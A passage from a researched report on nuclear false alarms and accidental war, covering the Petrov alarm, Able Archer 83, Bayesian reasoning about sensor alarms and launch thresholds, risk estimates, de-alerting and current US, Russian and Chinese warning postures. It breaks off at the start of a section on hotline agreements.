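Soviet policy probably included a plan to launch before impact as well as plans to wait. Danilevich's testimony is too specific to dismiss as confusion over words. Podvig's main opposing witnesses, Khromov and the retired rocket officer Valery Yarynich, knew the command system well but did not write the war plans. The plan to launch early was new in 1983, because it depended on warning satellites that had been in service for less than a year.

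Even if Danilevich and Korobushin were right, the satellite alarm of 26 September was not enough on its own to trigger a launch, because Korobushin's system also needed confirmation from radar. The encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov* reports that Russia's mission to the United Nations has also said that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources, although the mission had an obvious interest in saying so. Sunlight on clouds over Montana could set off a satellite alarm, but it could not make warheads appear on radar. The radars should have begun to detect any real missiles about fifteen minutes after the first siren. When they detected none, the General Staff would have had confirmation of Petrov's report that the alarm was false.

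The dispute over Soviet policy therefore matters less for the Petrov alarm than for a case that never happened, in which satellites and radars both reported an attack by mistake, perhaps because someone had fed data from the same training exercise to both. If Podvig is right about the policy, the Soviet Union would still have waited for an explosion, but if Korobushin is right, it might have launched.

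Documents could settle much of this, but almost none are available. Nobody outside Russia has published the commission's report, the General Staff's log for that night or the launch procedures in force at the time. When Hines asked one of Danilevich's colleagues for a copy of the secret strategy manual, the colleague laughed. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote in 2000 that it was unclear how a launch would have been authorised in September 1983, so the procedure Podvig now describes may be more clearly defined than the one that existed then. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on "reliable data" about incoming missiles, but that does not show what Soviet leaders intended in 1983. No published account describes Soviet leaders issuing a preliminary command that night, or Russian leaders issuing one in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off another alarm.

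Petrov made a political judgement that the Americans would not attack out of the blue, but others in Moscow were less sure of that in the autumn of 1983. Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, and this time the Soviet warning came from a source other than a satellite.

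## Did Soviet leaders mistake a NATO exercise for an attack in 1983?

In November 1983, staff at NATO headquarters rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet listeners picked up their messages, and parts of the Soviet air force prepared for war. The equipment worked correctly, unlike in the NORAD and Petrov alarms, when computers reported missiles that did not exist. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow thought NATO was using the exercise to hide a first strike.

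### Operation RYAN

By then Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for strategic warning of such an attack for more than two years. Yuri Andropov began the search in 1981 as head of the KGB. The National Security Archive (2018) published two secret speeches from that spring in which he told KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The search became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov became the country's leader in November 1982.

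In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, and report on fallout shelters, stocks in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. At least once every two weeks they had to report on the government bodies that would be involved in a nuclear war. In the instructions, headquarters warned that NATO might disguise its preparations for an attack as manoeuvres or training.

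The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds a translation of a fuller November 1984 catalogue of warning signs. The historian Simon Miles describes some of its entries in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), including unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, several former presidents arriving in Washington, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

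Most of these things can happen for reasons unconnected with war, and with a long enough list some of them almost always will. The final list had 292 signs. If each had an independent one in a hundred chance of appearing innocently in any two-week reporting period, officers would see at least one sign in about 19 periods out of 20.

The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said stations had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. His station ignored Moscow's demands until it became clear they were serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent reports that he later thought might have fed the fear. Headquarters could easily have taken such reports as confirmation, although its own questions had prompted them. It had also told officers to expect an attack disguised as an exercise, so learning that something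 was an exercise could not reassure them.

Miles thinks writers have exaggerated RYAN's importance. The KGB saw it mainly as a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and a month before Able Archer the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" were still to come. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks about a new detection system in August 1984. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time". This is good evidence that no computer raised an alarm in November 1983. But the stations' reporting did not depend on a computer, and it had started nine months earlier.

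Andropov's beliefs are hard to determine. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", but added that he might be wrong. When he met the American envoy Averell Harriman in June 1983, he warned four times of nuclear war through miscalculation, according to the National Security Archive. He had particular reason to fear a decapitating strike, because NATO was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany and he believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

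### What was new in the exercise

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages but no combat units took part. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, according to NATO's summary, which Jones (2013) published in *The 1983 War Scare*. In the script, "Orange", representing the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, had attacked across Europe and used chemical weapons. "Blue", representing NATO, fired nuclear weapons at fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. This did not stop the invasion, so Blue fired more on the last morning.

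Soviet observers had watched earlier exercises in the series, but this one differed in ways they could detect. British intelligence reported in March 1984 that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces started on general alert. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise raised them to general alert in stages, as would happen in a real crisis. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, that staff moved to an alternate war headquarters, and that staff several times mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes". Earlier that autumn, in a related exercise, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights that kept radio silence.

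Other changes should have been reassuring. NATO's commander had decided to reduce the scale of the nuclear exchange, and there was less nuclear activity than in previous years. According to Miles, President Reagan and other senior figures stayed out of the exercise so that Moscow would see it was only a rehearsal. Before the exercise, an East German military report described the script and explained that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation.

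### The Soviet alert and General Perroots's advice

Leonard Perroots was head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe. He described the Soviet response in a January 1989 memorandum, when he was retiring as a lieutenant general. State Department historians later printed the memorandum in an *Editorial Note* to their official collection of documents.

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, which suggested to Perroots's analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried before. A later American intelligence report found that the Soviet 4th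 Air Army had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Jones and colleagues report that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that all flights except intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November.

The timing is puzzling because the alert began five days before NATO's official start date. Perroots thought the exercise began on 3 November, and British intelligence gave the dates as 2–11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes those dates, citing a US Air Force report. The preliminary messages may explain the difference. Soviet commanders had another reason to be vigilant, since 7 November was the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and officers at some missile sites heard that their alert was because of the holiday. But American analysts who had seen the intercepted communications described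 the air force alert as a reaction to Able Archer.

On 5 November, Perroots learned of the alert in East Germany and told his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots advised him to watch carefully but said there was not enough evidence to justify a real alert. Minter left the forces as they were, and several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

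An American alert could have been dangerous because NATO was already rehearsing one. Staff at Ramstein and other bases were simulating the preparation of combat aircraft, and the exercise's imaginary forces were at a raised alert level called State Orange. Gordievsky later reported that analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from State Orange. If American crews had started arming aircraft for real, Soviet observers would have seen the rehearsal turn into the attack preparations they had orders to look for.

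Minter could wait, unlike SAC's duty officer in June 1980, but he and Perroots were poorly informed. They did not know about the 4th Air Army, and American intelligence took a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, partly because a weekend and the holiday hid the change. Perroots wrote that if he had known then what he found out later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". The officials who reviewed his memorandum said he also worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert, even with better intelligence.

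So the Americans may have helped keep the peace by failing to notice much of what the Soviet forces were doing. Better intelligence would not necessarily have led to a better decision, unless someone had also told Perroots that the Soviet units might be acting out of fear.

### Two American verdicts

US intelligence agencies gave their first full judgement in May 1984, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). It stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The agencies had seen no general move to combat readiness and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. They thought Moscow's talk of war was mostly propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and stir up peace movements in the West.

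They also admitted that they knew too little about the Soviet leaders' state of mind, how those leaders made decisions, and how they interpreted American exercises. These are large gaps in an estimate of whether an exercise had frightened those leaders. The State Department then asked for a version to share with NATO allies, and the editors removed every mention of Able Archer.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the White House, reopened the question after Perroots complained in 1989. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In February 1990 the board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt a NATO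 strike or retaliate against one. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

The board was more cautious about what Soviet commanders had believed. It wrote that they "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It was firmer in criticizing the 1984 estimate, saying the analysts had settled on one explanation and explained away facts that did not fit, when they should have set out several possibilities and compared the risk of being wrong about each. That criticism holds even if the analysts' conclusion was correct.

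### What the evidence can support

Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that the exercise nearly caused a war. He remembered that KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram, and Miles notes that KGB officers then in Washington did not recall seeing it. Gordievsky himself never believed that NATO was about to attack, and he suspected that RYAN might be a move in internal Soviet politics.

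He also knew nothing about the air force alert, so his story is independent of the intercepts. But neither shows what the political leaders believed. The telegram, if it existed, would show that KGB headquarters was circulating alarming reports, and the intercepts show that air commanders took precautions.

The military movements are the firmest evidence, because American intelligence recorded them at the time, but sceptics emphasise how limited they were. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), Miles argues that alerting a small part of the Soviet forces would have made little sense if Moscow expected a nuclear war. He also disputes that the details about the jamming equipment prove that any aircraft carried nuclear weapons. In his earlier article, he points out that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack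 would have been most likely. This is a strong argument, though the halt in flying apparently lasted until the next day. On the question of scale, the advisory board made the fair point that the 1984 analysts never specified what a frightened but defensive Soviet Union would have done differently.

Retired Soviet officials mostly deny that there was a scare. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff strategist, remembered great tension in 1983 but said nobody believed an attack was likely. Another General Staff officer said they monitored NATO's nuclear communications every hour and expected to recognise a real release order. Both sides of the debate quote General Viktor Yesin of the missile forces. The National Security Archive cites him as saying that his unit and others went on combat alert while the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders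 knew it was an exercise. These statements are compatible, because officers can prepare for an attack they do not expect.

These interviews took place years later, and Soviet generals had reasons not to admit to panic. Records from the time are better evidence, and they also suggest there was no crisis among the top leaders. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down the South Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Andropov was seriously ill and could have discussed the exercise from his sickbed, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

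Some Soviet writing does express fear of a disguised attack. Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister, declared in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. His statement appeared during a campaign against the Pershing missiles, so it could have been propaganda. But a confidential General Staff journal repeated the point to Soviet officers in February 1984, when it would not have reached the Western voters such propaganda was meant to influence.

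Soviet leaders therefore probably did not mistake Able Archer for an attack. Some of their air commanders seem to have taken the possibility seriously enough to arm aircraft, much as SAC started its bombers' engines in 1980 on data it already distrusted. The danger was in how each side might have responded to the other's precautions. "Hair trigger" reasonably describes that risk, but the evidence does not support the popular claim that Moscow was about to launch.

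A mistaken belief about an enemy's intentions is also harder to correct than a false sensor reading. Radar could show that the Petrov alarm was false, but in November it could not have ruled out a NATO attack planned for later in the week.

### The deleted pages

In 2025 the State Department reissued the volume containing Perroots's memorandum without the 15 pages on Able Archer. The National Security Archive put them back online on 14 November 2025 under the title *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*. According to the *Washington Post*, this was the first known time the department had removed declassified documents it had already published in this series.

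The Archive had asked in 2021 for a copy of the original memorandum, and the CIA refused. A judge upheld the refusal on the grounds that the CIA had not been properly involved in the document's release, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. Neither court ordered the department to delete what it had printed. An official told the *Post* that the department "was not required to provide public notice".

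The missing pages contained evidence for both sides. They included Perroots's warning, the historians' own judgement that Soviet motives remain unclear, and a 1988 record of the recollections of Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser. McFarlane said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that the United States should not let either possibility affect it. But in his diary the week after the exercise, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them.

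The posting also included a previously unpublished CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact expected a nuclear war to begin. The CIA analysts did not know how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created or used for their own ends. But they found that the Soviets strongly preferred to strike first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent, and they thought the Pershing missiles had strengthened this preference. If Soviet commanders had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, they might not have waited for a missile to appear on radar before striking.

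The best check on Gordievsky's story would be the documents from KGB headquarters that he gave to Western intelligence. American analysts used them for a report in 1985, but the CIA has told the Archive that it cannot find that report.

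## How should a false alarm be weighed against a missed attack?

An officer who sees missiles on a warning screen needs to know how likely the attack is to be real. Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to calculate this. A president also needs to know how high the probability must be before a launch makes sense, which depends on how much harm would come from launching on a false alarm and from failing to launch during a real attack.

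### How much an alarm proves

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year.

In 100 million ordinary days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 274,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 2,800 would mean a real attack. Nearly all the alarms would be false, even with a good sensor, because attacks are so rare.

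Suppose a second sensor of a different kind had the same record, and the two failed independently. Both would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. The second would also raise a false alarm on one in 365 of the days when the first did, or about 750 days. When both reported an attack, they would be right in 98 cases out of about 850, or 12 per cent.

Suppose the daily chance of attack rises to one in a thousand during a crisis. Over 100,000 days, there would be 100 attacks and only 274 false alarms from the first sensor. An alarm from one sensor would then be real 27 per cent of the time, and an alarm from both sensors would be real 99 per cent of the time.

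The sensors are the same in both cases, and only the estimate of the enemy's intentions has changed. A government that has convinced itself that a surprise attack is likely will therefore believe alarms that a calmer government would dismiss. KGB stations had to report alarming signs whether or not they believed them, and their reports were making an attack seem more likely.

The example makes two simplifications, the first of which understates the chance that agreement between sensors means a real attack, while the second overstates it. It counts any two alarms on the same day as agreement, whereas real officers would expect the times and places to match. If the alarms had to come within an hour of each other, the 12 per cent would rise to about 61 per cent. It also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and watching more closely. If each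 sensor raised ten times as many false alarms in a crisis, agreement between them would mean a real attack only 57 per cent of the time.

Officers can also consider what an alarm shows. Stanislav Petrov doubted his alarm because it showed only five missiles. If one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few, and false alarms usually show only a few missiles, his alarm was a hundred times weaker as evidence than one showing a full attack. Even with the crisis figures, such an alarm would be real about once in 280 cases.

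NORAD's officers used a cruder method to combine their evidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that a positive sign from any two was enough for a "high-confidence" report of an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. NORAD might even treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

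Taking intelligence into account is reasonable, and in the example the crisis raises the probability that an attack is real more than a second sensor does. But that probability is still only 27 per cent. A president who heard "high confidence" would probably not realise that the alarm was more likely to be false than true.

### Why a shared computer matters so much

The second sensor is valuable only because it would rarely give a false alarm at the same time as the first. Suppose both sensors send their data through one computer, and the computer causes one in ten of the false alarms. Those alarms would appear on both displays about 27,400 times in 100 million ordinary days, compared with 98 real attacks that both sensors detected.

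| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, ordinary day | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two independent sensors | 12% | 99% |
| Two sensors, one in ten false alarms shared | 0.3% | 78% |

Even if only one false alarm in a hundred came from the computer, the ordinary-day figure would fall from 12 to about 3 per cent. If every false alarm came from the computer, the second sensor would add no evidence. In November 1979 officers could recognise the false attack in NORAD's computers because some sensor data reached them by another route.

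Requiring two sensors to agree also makes a missed attack more likely. If both must report an attack before anyone believes it, the pair will miss 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. If either is enough, the pair will miss only one attack in 10,000 but will raise two false alarms a year. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, who taught at the US National Defense University, complained in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* that software waiting for several sensors to agree may never report an event that one of them detected. They wrote that people who worked on the system for detecting nuclear explosions called this "the silent sensor syndrome".

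### The launch rule

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and M the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real.

A launch does harm by mistake only if there is no attack, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Waiting does extra harm only if there is an attack, so its expected loss is p × M. Launching is the better choice only if p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, this means:

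**launch only if p is greater than F/(F + M).**

If waiting during a real attack would do as much harm as launching on a false alarm, the president should launch only when an attack is more likely than not. If waiting would do a hundredth as much harm, the probability of an attack must be above 99 per cent. If it would do three times as much harm, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and in the example a single sensor's alarm during a crisis would be enough to justify launching.

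M is easy to exaggerate. Launching missiles does not stop the incoming warheads, so they would do the same damage either way, except to the missiles already launched. M includes only what a prompt launch could save: the weapons that would otherwise be destroyed on the ground, the ability to order retaliation, and whatever the retaliation might prevent the enemy from doing next. F includes millions of deaths in the country attacked by mistake, and very probably an equally destructive reply. For M to be as large as F, a leader would have to think that losing the chance to retaliate was as bad as a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened.

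Forces that can survive an attack make M smaller. If submarines at sea can retaliate tomorrow, a president loses little by waiting, and the threshold rises close to certainty. Preparing for a surprise attack can therefore protect a country against its own mistakes too, as Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1958. Soviet planners who expected to ride out an attack and retaliate with a small surviving force had the same reason to wait.

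Fear of a decapitating strike has the opposite effect. Surviving submarines are little use if nobody is alive to send them an order, so leaders who expect to die in the first few minutes may think they will lose the ability to retaliate if they wait. The war plan can also make M larger. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that planners had never accepted riding out the first wave and had built a system that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. According to Blair, the plan relied so heavily on a prompt launch to destroy the most critical Soviet targets that a president could hardly choose to wait.

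The same rule explains why SAC started its bombers' engines so readily in June 1980. If losing the bombers was 10,000 times worse than a needless alert, it made sense to act on a one-in-10,000 chance of attack. Even a lone alarm on an ordinary day makes an attack at least that likely. The threshold would be higher in a crisis, when the enemy might respond with an alert of its own.

A president can use the rule only if there is time. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calculated how long a president would have to decide after waiting for both satellites and radar. The president would have roughly 13 to 20 minutes in an ICBM attack, but at most two and a half minutes, and possibly none, if the missiles came from a submarine. In a submarine attack, a president might therefore have to choose between launching on weaker evidence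 and not launching in time.

### Estimates of the risk

Marsh also tried to estimate how often the system might produce a mistaken launch. NORAD held six threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983, which she treated as one false alarm a year. If a president was willing to launch on a warning from just one kind of sensor, an accidental war could become possible about once a year.

If the president waited for two kinds of sensor to report an attack, both would have to be wrong at once to cause a mistaken launch. Marsh assumed that the false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. With an ICBM attack apparently 30 minutes away, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has about 19,467 such periods, so with one false alarm a year, this coincidence should happen about once in 19,467 years.

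Marsh's model shows why two kinds of sensor are better than one, but it gives a poor estimate of the risk. It assumes that the sensors are completely independent and leaves out faults in NORAD's computers, where the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 began, even though her data included faults of this kind.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a far more worrying result. They modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch and concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. NORAD's data implied that, under that policy, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

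The result depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticised earlier work by Crissey and Sennott for including every missile display conference called to evaluate a possible threat, and for assuming that retaliation would be automatic if officers took too long to resolve one. There were 255 of these conferences in 1983. Such assumptions can produce a high figure. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences, and if one in thirty ran past the deadline for a decision, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 50 per cent. But a president might still refuse to launch, so an unresolved conference would not necessarily lead to war. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the 1986 paper did not estimate how likely a crisis was.

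Barrett and colleagues tried to supply the missing steps with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller failures could combine into a disaster. In their model, a false alarm had to occur, officers had to take it seriously enough to bring in the president, and the president had to decide to launch. They gave each step a range of probabilities and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations from those ranges.

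The model's base case, which allowed for mistaken launches in calm periods as well as crises, gave a median risk of 0.9 per cent a year for the United States and Russia together, and a mean of 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. When the model ruled out mistaken launches in calm periods, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

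The weakest step is estimating whether a president would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching because of a false alarm, when a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995, and no leader has ever launched. Their method treats every probability as equally likely at first and then adjusts for the evidence. With one case and no launch, it gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader to consider launching over a false alarm would do so. That figure rests on so little evidence that it reveals very little about presidents. The researchers acknowledge this problem and that their alarm data was about thirty years old. They also assumed that Russia's procedures were much like America's, which would overstate the danger if Pavel Podvig is right that Moscow meant to wait for explosions before launching.

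The historical record does not settle the matter either. No accidental nuclear war occurred in the 37 years the authors considered, but they calculated that this rules out only an annual risk above 8 per cent. Even with an annual risk of 2 per cent, the chance of getting through those years without such a war would have been 47 per cent.

Other estimates cover nuclear war from any cause. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, put the risk of a full-scale war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. Carl Lundgren used Bayes's theorem in *What Are the Odds?* to estimate that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years had been more than 50 per cent. That is also about 1 per cent a year if the risk was constant.

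The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis from Hellman, and their alarm rates and decision times largely from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues. An error in the early work could therefore reappear in the later results.

More recent work has been cautious about estimating the probability of nuclear war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that there is little direct evidence for such an estimate. A RAND paper found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The estimates are still useful for comparing policies and finding the steps that matter most, but a figure such as 1 per cent a year is too uncertain to rely on.

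### Should missiles come off alert?

Blair spent much of his career arguing that the United States and Russia should give up the ability to launch within minutes, a change known as de-alerting. Most proposals would add a delay of hours, days or longer before anyone could fire a missile. A false alarm would then be over before a launch was possible.

He thought the end of the Cold War had changed very little. In the 1990s the two countries agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this "added not a single second" to the time needed for a launch. In 2014 hundreds of land-based missiles could still be fired in two minutes, and hundreds more on submarines in twelve. He also worried about hackers. A Pentagon investigation in the 1990s had found that outsiders could take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would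 not immediately obey an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because they might lose their missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed.

Kimball makes the related argument that prompt launch is unnecessary, because enough American and Russian weapons would survive even a massive attack to devastate the attacker. His argument amounts to a claim that M in the launch rule is small.

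Defenders of prompt launch worry more about missed attacks. Nuño and Standley begin with two Army privates operating a radar in Hawaii on the morning of 7 December 1941. The privates detected more than fifty aircraft 137 miles away, checked their equipment and reported the sighting, but headquarters told them the planes were friendly. Nuño and Standley fear that today's operators would also look for a harmless explanation, and that an enemy might cause false alarms on purpose until nobody believed a real one. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, cites the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 as another case in which waiting for certainty had dire consequences.

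These cases show that people do miss attacks, but the victims in 1941 and 1973 did not have to decide whether to start a nuclear war because of a warning. Hawaii's defenders could have sent up fighters and called them back. The nuclear equivalent is to launch bombers, which can also be called back. Missed attacks are therefore a good reason to act early on warnings, but not to fire missiles.

The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Nuño and Standley quote, also claimed that keeping missiles on alert "maximizes decision time". If a president intends to launch before the warheads land, missiles that can launch faster do allow a later decision. But the argument fails if the president is willing to wait for the attack to end, since there is then no deadline.

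In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat, thought that critics and defenders were often arguing about different things. He agreed with the critics that both countries kept missiles ready to launch on warning, but he agreed with the defenders that having the option was different from having a policy of using it. He also doubted that earlier reductions in alert were a useful precedent, because the thousands of warheads that the two countries took off alert in 1991 were mostly on weapons they no longer wanted.

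A promise to keep missiles off alert is hard to check. In a crisis, both countries might rush to ready their missiles, and each might mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. To avoid these problems, Podvig suggested that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time. An enemy would never know when the missiles were unready, so it could not pick a safe moment to attack. When Barrett and colleagues tested this in their model, the median risk fell by about half if both countries did it half the time. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast reduced the risk by about two-thirds, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. Both results assume that the change would not make a deliberate attack more likely.

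Defenders of prompt launch dispute that assumption. The launch rule applies once an alarm has sounded, but they argue that being ready to launch makes a real attack less likely beforehand. At the example's rate of one attack in 2,700 years, readiness would not be worth it if it caused even one mistaken war of similar size in that time. A defender would reply that attacks are so unlikely because the missiles are ready. No experiment can settle this, but the argument is weaker for a country with submarines that an enemy cannot find, because an attacker would face retaliation even if it destroyed the land-based missiles before they launched.

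Ford proposed making it safer to wait, whatever the alert level. He wanted missile defences and, above all, command posts and communications that would survive an attack, so that a president could credibly ride it out. This seems the most promising approach, because it reduces M without requiring either country to trust the other. It would be expensive, and missile defences might make an opponent more worried about its own ability to retaliate. Leaders would also have to believe in it, since a president who expected to die within six minutes would still be under pressure to launch.

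### Where the United States, Russia and China stand

The United States still keeps the option of prompt launch. In its 2018 review, it promised to keep part of the force on alert every day. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, has described an instruction for US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, to use two independent kinds of sensor to judge how serious a possible missile attack is.

The Trump administration was still working on a new nuclear strategy review in August 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). That month Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said a regional nuclear conflict was a greater danger than a massive surprise strike (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, 2026). *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was "increasing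 [nuclear] options available to the President". If Colby is right about the danger, future alarms are more likely to come during a crisis, when a single false reading is most convincing.

Russia's published doctrine now clearly allows launch on warning. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles had been launched at Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which appears to include aircraft and cruise missiles. Many of these can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and radar cannot show which they are carrying.

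Podvig accepts that this wording permits a launch based only on warning data, but he doubts that Russia would prefer to launch that way. The government may have written it to keep an attacker guessing, and the reasons that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions still apply. American officials have said similar things about their own option for decades, so a declared right to launch on warning is weak evidence that a country intends to do so.

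China is moving towards launch on warning after many years of relying on a small force that could ride out an attack. The Pentagon assessed in a December 2025 report that China uses infrared satellites and several large radars to detect incoming ICBMs, so that it can strike back before the first warhead explodes (cited in Richter and Tom, 2026, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*). Chinese writers call this an "early warning counterstrike".

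China therefore has both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom think it probably has no rule that both must confirm an attack. They found that Chinese military researchers were more interested in combining data from many sensors, often with machine learning, to produce one fast verdict. This can reduce random errors and keep the system working if one sensor fails. But officers who see only the combined verdict may not be able to tell whether the satellites and the radars each detected an attack. As with the shared computer in the example, a mistake in the software could then look like agreement between the sensors.

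Countries also seem to weigh the two errors differently. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. More recently, a Chinese military university praised a weapons researcher for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. A country with a smaller force has some reason to worry more about missed attacks, because fewer of its weapons may survive one and it may therefore lose more by waiting.

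Some Chinese experts do worry about false alarms. A writer in the military's official newspaper used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But human control would not solve the problem of a combined verdict if the person in charge had no independent evidence to check it against. Richter and Tom had to infer China's procedures from journals and official statements, and they say no outsider can be very confident about them. China may have an unpublished two-sensor rule.

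## What did governments build to handle accidents and misreadings, and has it worked?

A government that doubts a warning of attack can check it against another sensor, as NORAD's officers did, or ask the other side. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

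Between 1963 and 2000, Washington and Moscow signed at least six agreements intended to keep an accident or a misreading from starting a war. Governments therefore planned for accidents as well as deliberate attack, although they turned to accidents later and spent far less on them.

According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 without conclusive results. The American and Soviet governments later proposed better communications, but only as part of broad disarmament plans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, the United States suggested that they could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted a direct link the following April.

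### What the agreements required

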